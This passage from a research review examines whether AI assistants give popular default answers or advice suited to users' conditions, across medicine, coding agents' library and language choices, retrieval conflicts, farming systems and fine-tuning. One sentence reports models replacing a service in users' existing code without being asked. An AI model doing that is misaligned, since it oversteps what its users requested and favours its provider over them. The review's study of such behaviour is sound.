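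The size of the increase is less certain than its direction, because a model did the scoring and no clinicians checked it. The judge also had different instructions for the second scoring. It had to consider whether each part of the profile created extra risk, and it could deduct a point for users with several vulnerabilities. That rule can't explain all of the change, since 12.5% to 14.9% of conversations lost at least three points. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also point out that the judge rated harm as more likely and more severe on scales that had stayed the same, but it did so after looking for reasons the user might be vulnerable. Scoring the same replies with another user's profile would have shown how much of the increase came from the changed instructions.

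The percentages don't apply to health conversations in general either, because the volunteers were not representative of their countries, and conversations with a usable history were riskier than average even before the judge saw that history.

### What happens when users state more facts

The scoring method came from an earlier experiment in *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and money that contained no personal details. OpenAI's o3 scored the answers with and without descriptions of imaginary users. The descriptions lowered the average score from about 5 to 3 out of 7 for highly vulnerable users, such as people with a chronic illness and little money or support. The models that wrote the answers didn't have these descriptions, so the result shows only that one answer doesn't suit everyone.

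In a second test, the researchers added up to five facts about the user to each question. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the scores o3 gave when it had no description of the user. The gap may have remained because the models failed to use the facts they were given, or because the other facts in the 14-item profiles mattered too. The five facts people said they would mention were nearly the same as the five that professionals considered most relevant, so people's choice of facts was not the main problem. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against human experts' scores.

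### Models and clinicians in Kenya

Models did much better in a study that gave them fuller information. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 507 written cases from Kenyan nurses. Five models and a group of Kenyan doctors answered the nurses' questions. Six experienced Kenyan family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them.

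| What the physicians rated | Kenyan clinicians | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 to 4.72 |
| Few omissions of critical information | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54 to 4.81 |
| Attention to regional, cultural and resource factors | 4.33 | 4.86 (o3, the highest) |

This is good evidence that models trained mostly on text from richer countries can give advice that local experts consider suitable. In particular, o3 scored higher than local clinicians on regional factors, where a model that relied on common answers would probably do badly.

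But the prompt made this easier by telling each model to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, suit its advice to a community nurse there, and use local guidelines. Most people who ask an assistant about their health don't give such instructions. The nurses had also already written down the facts of the case, whereas a real consultation involves examining the patient and working out what to ask.

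The comparison with clinicians was also uneven. More than half of the clinicians had less than a year of experience. They wrote their answers by hand as practical guidance for a trained nurse. Their median answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. Longer answers have more room for guidelines and warnings, and their length may have shown raters which answers came from a model. The raters often disagreed, with kappa values between −0.10 and 0.55. Mwaniki and colleagues caution that a clinician's low score may reflect a sensible adaptation to limited resources.

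A high rating for attention to local factors also doesn't show that those factors changed the recommended treatment. An answer can mention Kenyan guidelines and still recommend a drug that the nurse's clinic doesn't stock. Testing this would require two versions of each case, like the MedEinst pairs, with the drug available in only one. A similar test could change only the country, since national guidelines differ on matters such as when to order a scan.

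## Which tools and libraries coding assistants choose

Software is a good test of whether assistants choose what is popular over what fits. Researchers can count how often people download a tool, and they can often check whether it fits by running the code, whereas experts can disagree about which portfolio suits a client. The choice also has direct consequences, because a coding agent (an assistant that edits files and runs commands) installs what it picks.

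Tests can't always show whether a coding assistant was right to add a library, or package of ready-made code. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a program can pass its tests even if it adds a library that duplicates something the project already has. Favouring one library isn't proof of bias. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study of coding agents, rejects an even spread of choices as the standard of comparison because the candidates are rarely equally suitable.

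### Python and NumPy by default

Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models released between 2022 and 2024. They first gave each model 525 Python tasks, three times each, without naming the libraries used in the reference solutions. All eight models used the same three libraries most: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts.

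The study's best-known figure is that in up to 45% of the tasks where a model used NumPy, that use departed from the reference solution. The published counts are also enough to calculate a rough version of the selectivity score from the car wash research. The table shows how often at least one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three answers used a library.

| Library | Reference solution uses it | Reference solution does without it | Selectivity |
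|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 85% | 50% | 0.36 |
| pandas | 85% | 21% | 0.65 |
| scikit-learn (machine learning) | 82% | 1% | 0.80 |

Scikit-learn is also widely used, but the model seldom added it where the reference solution did without it. Popularity alone therefore doesn't explain the overuse of NumPy, which may be handy for many small calculations. The prompts told the models to use at least one external library. One task asked for the averages of some random numbers, which Python can calculate without add-ons, so a model that had to import something might reasonably choose NumPy. But two models still favoured the same libraries when the researchers dropped this requirement. Using NumPy for an average isn't a mistake, though it adds software to install and maintain.

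Each model used 32 to 39 libraries, and the reference solutions used 34. The models were therefore about as varied as the solutions they were compared with, although the paper describes their library choices as lacking diversity.

The evidence on programming languages is stronger. On six sets of tasks that didn't name a language, the models used Python for 90% to 97% of the problems. Twist and colleagues then asked for the initial code of five projects they considered a poor fit for Python, such as a web server that handles many requests at once. They collected 100 answers per project from each model. Python was the most-used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a fast language that guards against memory errors.

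The researchers also asked the models to rank the best languages for the same projects. For a trading platform that must react with minimal delay, seven of the eight models ranked C++ first and the other ranked Rust first. Yet seven of the eight used Python most often when they wrote the code. Across all five projects, the language a model ranked first was also the one it used most in only 7 of 40 cases.

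When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to list the best languages before writing code, it went from writing every trading platform in Python to writing every one in C++. The instruction didn't mention C++, so the model must already have had the relevant knowledge, as in the car wash tests where stating the goal first led to the right answer. This is good evidence that a model can follow a default even when it would recommend something else if asked.

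It is less clear that Python's frequency in the training text created the default. Twist and colleagues note that Python became the language with the most contributors on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, only in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub's code should produce a more balanced mix of languages. They suspect that model developers favoured Python when selecting training data or during post-training, but they didn't test this.

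### The case for popular defaults

A popular tool usually has better documentation, and more people know how to use it, which makes programs built with it easier to maintain. Twist and colleagues add that established libraries often lead to more reliable code that works in more environments. A model probably also makes fewer mistakes with a library it has seen often. A less common library is therefore the right choice only when its benefits outweigh these advantages.

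Much of the study's evidence on libraries doesn't show that the alternatives were better. For example, the models used the established library Flask in 88% of their answers for a web server and the newer FastAPI in 9%. The researchers chose FastAPI for comparison because its count of GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, was growing faster. This growth shows FastAPI was becoming popular, but it doesn't show that FastAPI suited the project better.

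Python could be the right choice for the trading platform if the user knows no other language, since they couldn't fix a program written in C++. The prompts didn't say which languages the user knew, but the models had the same information when they recommended C++, so this doesn't explain why their code contradicted their advice. It also doesn't apply when a user says that speed matters most and that the team knows C++.

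Defaulting to popular tools may cause harm that no single user notices. If assistants keep choosing the same tools, later models will train on more code that uses them, and better new tools may be less likely to catch on.

### What Claude Code installs

In later studies, coding agents made choices that popularity explains less well. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, tested Anthropic's coding agent with three models in four small starter projects. They made requests such as "add user authentication" without naming a tool, and collected 2,430 responses across 20 tool categories.

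Custom code, which the agent writes itself instead of installing an existing tool, was the most common choice. It accounted for 252 of the 2,073 responses with an identifiable pick. The researchers checked 50 of the 252 by hand and found that about 80% really were custom code. That suggests a true total of about 200, which is still more than the 152 for the leading tool, GitHub Actions. The comparison favors custom code, though, because agents could choose it in many categories but could choose GitHub Actions in only one, the automatic testing and release of code.

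Amplifying, the research company where Ong and Vikati work, repeated the prompts with a later model, Claude Fable 5, and published the results in July 2026 as *What Fable Actually Chooses*. Custom code rose to 21% of the model's picks. In some categories, though, the model made the same choice every time. It chose GitHub Actions in all 55 picks in its category and Stripe in all 21 picks for payments.

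Assistants also chose newer tools over established ones. In the February study, Redux, a long-established tool for managing data in web apps, was never the main recommendation, although responses mentioned it 23 times. For connecting a JavaScript project to a database, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma 79% of the time and the newer Drizzle 21%, while Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle every time. These percentages come from at most 15 responses per model. Ong and Vikati suggest that more recent training data caused the shift, but the July study lists the same training cutoff, August 2025, for both models. A difference in post-training or in the mix of data seems more likely.

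The most common pick changed with the project's existing software in 13 of the 20 categories. The table shows Fable 5's most common picks for some of those categories and for automatic testing and release, where the pick didn't change.

| Need | Web app with a server (Next.js) | Python server | App that runs in the browser (React) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic testing and release | GitHub Actions, 100% | GitHub Actions, 100% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
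| Database | PostgreSQL, 67% | PostgreSQL, 73% | Supabase, 40% |
| Sending email | Resend, 86% | Custom code, 60% | Resend, 47% |
| Ready-made buttons and menus | shadcn/ui, 100% | Not tested | Mantine, 100% |

Some of the 13 changes were unavoidable, because a JavaScript testing tool is no use in a Python project. Others were choices, such as the set of buttons and menus. Next.js is built on React, so either set would have worked in both apps. The difference in email has a practical reason, since the Python server can send its own mail but the usual host for Next.js apps can't keep the necessary connection open.

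These results suggest that the agent doesn't simply install the best-known tool. If it did, it would have chosen Redux at least sometimes, and would not have switched between two tools that both worked. But the results are compatible with the agent picking whatever writers recommend most for that type of project. In the notation used earlier, that answer would come from P(a|q,c) instead of P(a|q), and a good adviser would often give the same one. Custom code may also be very common in the training text, even though rankings of tools leave it out.

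Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't tell whether a tool wins because it is better or because it appears more often in training data. Neither study tested how well the choices served the projects, but some of the stated reasons do suit them. Fable 5 justified writing its own cache, a temporary store of results, by noting that the Python server ran as a single process and had no database. All 16 times it wrote a custom cache, it named Redis, an established tool, as the replacement if the project grew.

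Amplifying sells private benchmarks to tool makers, so it benefits if they believe that agents' choices decide which products succeed. Its commercial conclusions therefore call for more caution than its counts. The counts also have a weakness, because in the February study Claude Code identified which tools its own responses had picked.

Different companies' agents also have different defaults. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code had different top picks in 5 of 12 categories. For running JavaScript, Claude Code chose Bun, which Anthropic had bought in December 2025, in 63% of 30 responses, compared with 13% for Codex. Codex chose Statsig, a tool for testing new features that OpenAI had bought, 27% of the time, while Claude Code never chose it. Ownership might explain these gaps, but so might differences in training data,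 and the study can't separate the two. A preference for one provider becomes a bigger problem if it overrides the user's setup. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) cites work by Zhang and others in which models sometimes replaced a service in existing code without being asked.

### How existing code overrides a default

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, changed a project's code and measured how this affected what four coding agents wrote next. They studied six conventions for which either of two options works, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. When there was no relevant code to copy, all four agents had the same default for each convention. When all the existing code used the other option, the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials.

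The prompts in this test told the agents to follow the project's conventions, so the result shows that they could set aside their defaults when told to, but not whether they would do so unprompted. When files for two kinds of data followed opposite conventions, the agents used the convention for the kind they were working on about 96% of the time.

An explicit instruction helps when a user wants something different from both the default and the existing code. In tests with two of the agents, a written rule that took priority over the existing code produced working code of the desired kind in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 38 when the prompt only gave an example. These were simple choices between two options, so the agents may be less reliable when they have to work out which library suits a project.

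Real projects also seem to shape which libraries agents use. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to projects on GitHub. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, which the researchers contrast with the narrow preferences in the earlier study. But only 1.3% of the changes added a new library to a project, so much of the variety probably came from libraries the projects' owners had already installed.

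### When the version matters

Libraries change, so an assistant also has to write code for the right version. If the user doesn't specify one, models tend to choose old releases. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten models solve 1,000 programming problems and state which library versions to use. The models' choices clustered on a few popular releases that were 9 to 31 months older than the newest information in their training data. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks for which it stated versions included at least one release with a known security flaw. In most cases, the flaw was public before the model's training data ended.

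This pattern fits the popularity account well, because older releases have had more time to accumulate mentions. However, the researchers inferred the cause from the models' choices and didn't vary the training text. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying fixed version numbers from outside did.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 328 Python problems that do state a library version, mostly one from 2021 to 2023. It runs every answer with the stated version installed. One problem was to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the library Seaborn. GPT-4o-mini used a setting called "bw", which that version had replaced with two others.

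The best models solved 48% to 51% of the problems, even though most of the versions were old enough to be in their training data. Newer models would probably do better. The score doesn't show how often models wrote code for a more familiar version, because an answer can fail for many other reasons. To measure that, researchers would need to pair prompts for an old and a new version and record which version each wrong answer fits.

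As a rough guide to how often models use outdated commands, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, cite an earlier study that found rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. They then tested 11 older or smaller models on 270 library updates from after the models' training data ended, first including a short description of each update in the prompt and then adding full documentation.

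| | Short description | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that at least partly adopted the update | 75% | 93% |
| Share of those answers that ran | 43% | 66% |
| Approximate share of all answers that adopted the update and ran | 32% | 62% |

When models had documentation and were told to reason and check the code, only 195 of the 2,970 answers ignored the update entirely. Of those 195, 16% used the old command, or about 1% of all answers. The true share of outdated code may be higher, since another 42% of the 195 left out what the update required, which could include keeping an old setting. Even so, most of the remaining failures were answers that adopted the update but didn't run, often because the model gave the new command the wrong inputs.

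Documentation also raised GPT-4.1's success rate on Misra and colleagues' problems, from 48.5% to 58.5%. Letting the model see the error from a failed test and try again raised the rate to 63.4%. A coding agent can do this without the user's help, an advantage over an assistant that recommends a medicine or an investment and never sees the result.

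## Whether retrieval and supplied documents change the answer

Coding assistants usually followed new documentation when they had it, but the researchers had already picked the right pages for them. An assistant that searches for itself has to find those pages first. Finding documents and adding them to the prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It can replace a default answer with one that fits the user, but the documents it finds can also contain the same default answer.

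### Where the common answer can return

In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) describes retrieval as three decisions: which evidence to seek, which source to trust, and which retrieved passages to use. Any of these decisions can still lead an assistant to give the common answer instead of the right one.

Suppose a doctor in France asks which scan to order for a suspected stroke. US protocols start with a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding, while French ones emphasize an early MRI, as Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*. The table shows how a typical system handles the question.

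| Step | What happens | How the US answer can return |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The model writes search terms | The terms don't mention France |
| Search | A search engine or database finds matching documents | Most of the matches describe US practice |
| Ranking | Software orders the matches and keeps the first few | The French guideline is too far down the list |
| Reading | The model processes the documents it receives | It misses the key passage, or several pages with the US advice outweigh it |
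| Answer | The model writes its recommendation | It gives its default despite the document |

With retrieval, the assistant answers from P(a|q,c,d), where d is the set of retrieved documents. If the search used only the question q and not the conditions c, the documents will mostly describe the usual case. This may be one reason web search made recommended portfolios more alike.

Some systems use the result of one search to write the next. Huang points out that a wrong intermediate result can lead the remaining searches to a coherent answer about the wrong subject.

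A tester can find out which step failed by giving the model a verified passage directly. If the answer is right, the problem was probably in the search or the ranking. If it is still wrong, the tester can move the passage elsewhere in the prompt to see whether the model had overlooked it. The tester can also replace the passage with a plausible false one to see whether the model follows whatever it is given.

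### When US and other medical guidelines conflict

Bazerbachi and colleagues wrote 30 short patient descriptions. For each patient, a US guideline and one from France, Britain, Canada or a European society recommend different brain or spine imaging. They tested OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in March and April 2025. Some prompts contained only the description and asked which scan to order, while others also named the guideline to follow. Two neuroradiologists graded the answers and agreed on 93% of them.

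| Vignettes, out of 30 | o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline named, English: followed the US one | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| No guideline named, French: followed the US one | 26 | 24 | 25 |
| US guideline named: followed it | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Non-US guideline named: followed it | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Non-US guideline named, with web search: followed it | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| Non-US guideline named, with its full text: followed it | 27 | 24 | 26 |

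Naming the guideline had surprisingly little effect. A model that ignored the name and always gave the US recommendation would be right for half of the prompts that named one. The three models were right for 55% to 58%. Web search raised this to between 65% and 85%, and the full text raised it to between 87% and 95%. (The study's abstract says that the full text restored accuracy above 90% for all models, but the detailed results don't support this for Mistral.)

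The full text helped a lot, so the models could apparently apply non-US guidelines once they could read them. Most of their failures with these guidelines were probably due to missing or poorly recalled knowledge. Search helped less, presumably because it didn't always find the right text, although it may also have returned the right text alongside distracting pages.

Asking in French hardly changed the models' default, whereas in the earlier test of tax and public services, asking in Chinese had led them to strongly favour Chinese rules. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some of the competing guidelines were British or Canadian, and a question in French is no reason to follow a British guideline.

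The researchers write that the main cause is "almost certainly" an imbalance in the training data. Models from three continents shared the same default, which fits that explanation, but nobody counted how often each guideline appears in the training text. The researchers also suggest that human raters who judge answers by US standards may amplify the imbalance.

Google's MedGemma 1.5, a medical model released in January 2026, did no better. It followed a named non-US guideline for only 1 of the 30 English vignettes, compared with 15 for the US guidelines. It is far smaller than the other models, which may explain much of this.

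The sample is too small to rank the models reliably. A model that follows the guideline in 9 of 30 cases could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 17% to 48%. The researchers also chose cases in which guidelines conflict, so the 90% preference for US guidelines doesn't mean that 90% of all imaging questions would get unsuitable answers. Newer models may know more of the guidelines. The tests with search and full texts used the companies' chat websites, while the others used their programming interfaces, and this difference could account for some of the gain.

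### When a document contradicts the model

Even with the full guideline in the prompt, each model failed to follow it in 3 to 6 of the 30 non-US cases. The researchers suspect errors in reading the PDF files or difficulty finding the relevant passage. The model's prior may also have outweighed the document.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often this happens. They asked six models 1,294 questions on topics such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, first without a document and then with one. They used both correct documents and copies in which they had changed the answer, for example by doubling a dose. The table shows four of the models. The remaining answers matched neither the document nor the model's original answer.

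| Model | Only the document was right: followed it | Only the document was right: kept own answer | Only the model was right: followed the document | Only the model was right: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 4.2% | 31.3% | 58.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0% | 7.4% | 49.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 4.1% | 60.8% | 32.7% |
| Llama-3 | 79.3% | 4.1% | 52.9% | 20.8% |

These models rarely kept a wrong answer when the document gave the right one. They much more often replaced a correct answer with a false one from the document, which GPT-4o did in about 61% of cases. A user with unusual conditions may therefore get good advice if the assistant has the right document, but bad advice if it has one written for somebody else. The test was easier than giving real advice in one respect, because each document stated a short answer that the model only had to repeat, whereas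 applying a guideline to a patient takes more steps.

Models were also less likely to prefer the document when they were more confident in their original answer. For every extra 10 percentage points of probability a model gave that answer, it was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to prefer the document, depending on the topic. Wu and colleagues used this to improve accuracy by comparing the average token probabilities of the answers with and without the document, and keeping the original answer if its probability was higher. However, this made the models somewhat more likely to keep their own wrong answers. The method could work poorly for users with rare conditions, because a model may be very confident in an answer that is right for almost everyone else.

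*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that a fact's popularity was not the best predictor of whether a supplied text would change a model's answer. Models may also follow the text too readily. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) describes a "compliance regime", in which the retrieved text determines the answer even though the model's own knowledge supports a different one.

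Sometimes a model has already learned the right answer, and the prompt only has to specify the conditions, such as the date. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied four open models that gave outdated answers to questions such as who holds a certain position, even though other prompts could produce the newer fact. Adding a date to the start of the prompt produced the newer answer in 61% to 81% of these cases. The percentages exclude facts the models had never learned, where a date would not help.

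Whether a model should follow a document depends on the question. In Huang's example, a passage names the previous holder of an office, and copying that name is right if the user asks what the passage says but wrong if the user asks who holds the office today. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that conflicts between a model's answer and a document "need a prior, not a rule". When the user wants advice, the model's default answer and the document may both be correct, but for different people. The US stroke protocol, for example, can be correct without being the right one to follow in France. An assistant therefore has to check who a document is for as well as whether it is accurate.

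### When the documents disagree with one another

A search often returns several pages that disagree. Ideally, an assistant would give more weight to credible sources and count copies of the same claim only once. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on this. They showed each model two tables that gave different facts about a person, place or product, and asked which fact was right. The subjects were invented so that the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training.

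The researchers measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they added sources:

source preference = P(answer A with sources) − P(answer A without sources)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 55% without sources, and 70% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. On average across thousands of such pairs, 11 of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either individuals or social media users.

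Repetition reversed this preference. The researchers set a government agency against social media users in three ways and measured how far the preference moved.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| In two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| In two identical tables, from the same user | 30.0 points |
| In one table, attributed to two users | 6.2 points |

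Repeating a claim adds no evidence that it is true, though a second person's agreement may add some. The models reacted strongly to repeated text but only slightly to a second supporter. An assistant could therefore give the answer found on most web pages even when its search has found a better source. For example, a myth on five websites that copied one another could outweigh a single page from a health agency.

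Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Fine-tuning worked better for Gemma-3-4B, the one small model the researchers tried. They trained it to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and also instructed it to consider credibility. In a comparison between a government source and a claim with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, and the model kept 73% of its original preference for the government source.

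The models had to pick an answer without reasoning first. Newer models that do reason first might notice that two tables are identical. Removing exact duplicates would also have solved the problem in this experiment, but duplicates are harder to remove on the web, where copies often differ in wording.

Models also prefer some real sources to others. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories or research papers with equivalent content but different sources. The larger models had strong preferences, which tended to be similar across models. Some of these preferences suited the subject. When recommending papers for a seminar, models chose papers labelled as from the medical journal NEJM 96% of the time for medicine but 19% for computer vision.

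To look for a link with the training text, the researchers then searched ten large text collections for documents that mention both a news outlet and the phrase "journalistic standards". The models ranked Fox News low despite its high counts, and ranked CNN and the BBC high despite their low counts. The number of mentions therefore doesn't explain the preferences, but the training text still might, because a document that criticizes an outlet's standards counts as much as one that praises them. Later training also matters, since two models built from the same version of Llama had markedly different preferences.

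These preferences were hard to remove. In a test with real news about 3,855 events, telling models not to favour any source did little to reduce their bias and sometimes increased it. Yet in a shopping test, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time when told to prioritize price, up from 48%. Models may respond better to being told what to look for than what to ignore, although the two tasks are too different to be sure. A French doctor would probably do better to ask for the French guideline than for an answer without US bias, and better still to attach the guideline's text.

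### Limiting the search to local advice

Developers can also change the ranking so that local documents come first. Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) did this in *AgriRegion*, a system for farmers in North Carolina. Its collection includes more than 70,000 documents, among them textbooks, research papers and advice from the state's agricultural extension service, which turns research into guidance for farmers. The system scores each passage by its similarity to the question and by its distance from the user:

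distance score = 1 / (1 + d)

final score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × distance score

Here d is the distance between the user and the region the document covers, on a normalized scale, and α sets how much location counts. With α at 0.5, a less similar local document can overtake a distant one, as in this invented example:

| Document | Similarity | d | Distance score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
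| Guide from a distant state | 0.90 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| North Carolina bulletin | 0.80 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Distance is only a rough stand-in for the conditions that matter to a crop, such as soil and climate, which may be the same across the state border but different in the nearby mountains. The formula lowers the score of distant documents without excluding them, so a very relevant one can still rank first.

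Fanuel and colleagues tested the system on 160 questions. They scored each answer with several automatic measures that compared it with a reference answer. One of these, F1, measures word overlap, and a perfect score is 1.

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| AgriRegion | 0.82 |
| AgriRegion without retrieval | 0.67 |
| AgriRegion with random documents | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo without retrieval | 0.70 |

The most useful comparison is with the same system without retrieval, because AgriRegion also uses a model fine-tuned on farming questions. It shows that relevant documents brought the answers closer to the references, but not that the regional ranking helped, because none of the variants searched the same documents with the distance score turned off.

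The answers may also differ less than the scores suggest. In all six examples printed in the paper, GPT-4 Turbo gave essentially the same advice as AgriRegion. Both recommended a soil pH of 6.0 to 6.5 for corn and warned against storing cucumbers below about 50°F (10°C). AgriRegion often also mentioned North Carolina or the Southeast, but the correct temperature for storing cucumbers doesn't depend on the state. A better test would use questions whose answers depend on location and ask each one for two places.

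### Adding the patient's own data

A document written for the right group of people may still not fit the individual. Someone on dialysis who asks "Can I eat bananas?" needs different advice depending on their potassium level, the type of dialysis and how well their kidneys still work. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at three South Korean hospitals that tested whether adding these facts helps.

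Two chatbots used the same model, GPT-4o, and the same kidney guidelines. The general chatbot answered the banana question by saying that bananas are high in potassium and that people with kidney disease should limit them. The personalized one used the patient's test results, illnesses and medicines, and checked its advice against safety rules. If it had no recent potassium level, it asked for one. Given a level of 5.8 mEq/L, it advised against bananas and suggested alternatives with portion sizes.

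The researchers randomly assigned 45 patients to one of the chatbots or to usual care alone, and 42 completed the four weeks, 14 in each group. Patients rated how much they needed more information, from 1 (none) to 5 (urgent).

| Need for information after four weeks | Personalized chatbot | General chatbot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 2.93 | 3.86 | 3.71 |
| Diet | 2.93 | 3.86 | 3.57 |
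| Test results and symptoms | 3.43 | 3.93 | 3.71 |

For medicines and diet, patients with the personalized chatbot reported significantly less need for information than those with the general one. The difference from usual care was not significant, so the trial doesn't establish that either chatbot was better than none. Part of the gap between the chatbots arose because the general group's reported need rose during the trial. One of that group's most active users said general answers had forced him to ask more specific follow-up questions.

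The result is promising, but it concerns how informed patients felt. The trial didn't measure whether the advice was correct or whether patients' potassium levels improved, and the groups didn't differ significantly in their knowledge of kidney disease or how well they followed their treatment. Patients who feel no need for more information may be well informed or falsely reassured. The trial also can't separate the effect of the patient's data from that of the safety rules or the questions about missing facts.

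Some users of the general chatbot got tailored answers by describing their condition in each question, though one said it would have been more convenient if the chatbot already had that information. Personalization may mainly save effort for patients who know which facts matter. It could help other patients more, because the personalized chatbot asks for facts such as their potassium level.

### Calculating an answer for one farm

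Retrieval can only find advice that someone has written, and there may be none for a particular field in a particular season. A crop simulator can estimate how a plan would work with that field's soil and weather. In *Agri-SAGE*, Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose farming plans for maize in southern India and revise them after seeing the simulated results. For the drought year of 2019, the standard regional calendar recommended sowing in mid-June, which gave a simulated yield of 7,022 kg per hectare. The plan from the best AI method moved sowing a month earlier and yielded 8,825 kg in the simulation. But the simulator used the weather of the whole season, which no farmer could have known when sowing.

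A later system avoids this by updating its advice every week. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) combined the weather so far, a simulated seven-day forecast, and weather from the rest of a similar past season. A language model set limits on water and fertilizer, and a separate program searched within them for the most profitable plan. Over 11 seasons, average simulated yields were higher than with the standard calendar, by 15% on irrigated land and 22% on rain-fed land.

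The language model helped mainly by ruling out absurd plans. Without limits, the search program once applied more than 6,000 kg of nitrogen per hectare in a single week, and average profit fell by 76%. Fixed limits based on the regional calendar gave slightly higher profits than the language model's limits, but caused more environmental damage and allowed some impractical doses.

All of these gains are simulated, and the advice was evaluated in the same simulator that helped choose it. The standard calendar was also a weak baseline, because the simulated farmer kept irrigating on schedule even after heavy rain. Field trials would show how much of the advantage remains when real farmers adjust the calendar.

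## Whether fine-tuning produces advice that fits the conditions

Retrieval adds information to the prompt each time a model answers a question. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, so the information no longer has to be in the prompt. Developers often fine-tune a model to make its advice more local, and this usually does change the advice, but the advice may still not depend on the user's conditions.

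### Three things fine-tuning might do

Fine-tuning might add local facts that the model lacked, such as which pesticides an Indian state has approved. It might replace one default with another, so that everyone gets the Indian answer instead of the American one. Or it might teach the model to fit its advice to the conditions. Any of these changes can raise the score on a test that resembles the training examples.

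Suppose a model tells everyone to boil water for one minute. A developer fine-tunes it on questions from people in La Paz and Cusco, two cities above 3,000 metres, where the right answer is always three minutes. The table shows what the model might learn and how it would then do on three test questions.

| What the model has learned | Question from La Paz | Question from a port at sea level | Question from an unfamiliar village at a stated 2,800 metres |
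|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet: always "one minute" | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| A new default: always "three minutes" | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Local facts: "three minutes" for La Paz and Cusco only | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The rule: elevation decides | Right | Right | Right |

More questions from La Paz can't be used to distinguish the last three rows, because accuracy on them rises from 0% to 100% in each case. This happens even if the model has only swapped one default for another and its selectivity is still zero. Questions from the port reveal the new default, and questions from the village reveal memorized facts. A good test therefore needs conditions that were absent from the training examples, including some that call for a different answer.

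In this example the new default is probably the easiest thing to learn, because "three minutes" is right in every training example, so the model never needs to consider elevation. Adding examples from the coast would change that, though the model could still memorize the answer for each town.

Some existing tests have part of the right design. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition on everyday knowledge across cultures, often uses the same English question for several regions with different answer options, so a model can't rely on one memorized answer per question.

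Fine-tuning can teach a model a single rule that covers every case, as it did when Llama 3 learned to decode words that were not in its training examples, but advice rarely depends on only one rule.

### A farm assistant for Bihar

Digital Green, which runs a farm advice service, tested fine-tuning using 11,966 real questions from farmers about 60 crops in the Indian state of Bihar (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026, *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*). Four agricultural experts corrected AI-written answers and added details such as local planting calendars and approved pesticides. The researchers then split the corrected answers into 110,723 short facts, for example how much urea to give rice 21 days after transplanting.

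The researchers fine-tuned several models to respond to a question with a list of the relevant facts, which a separate model then turned into a friendly reply. The paper calls the first step "fact retrieval", but the fine-tuned model has to recall the facts from its training, because the system doesn't search any documents when it answers.

Singh and colleagues tested the models on 1,197 questions kept out of the training set. Recall is the share of the experts' facts that a model gave, and precision is the share of the model's facts that were also in the experts' answer.

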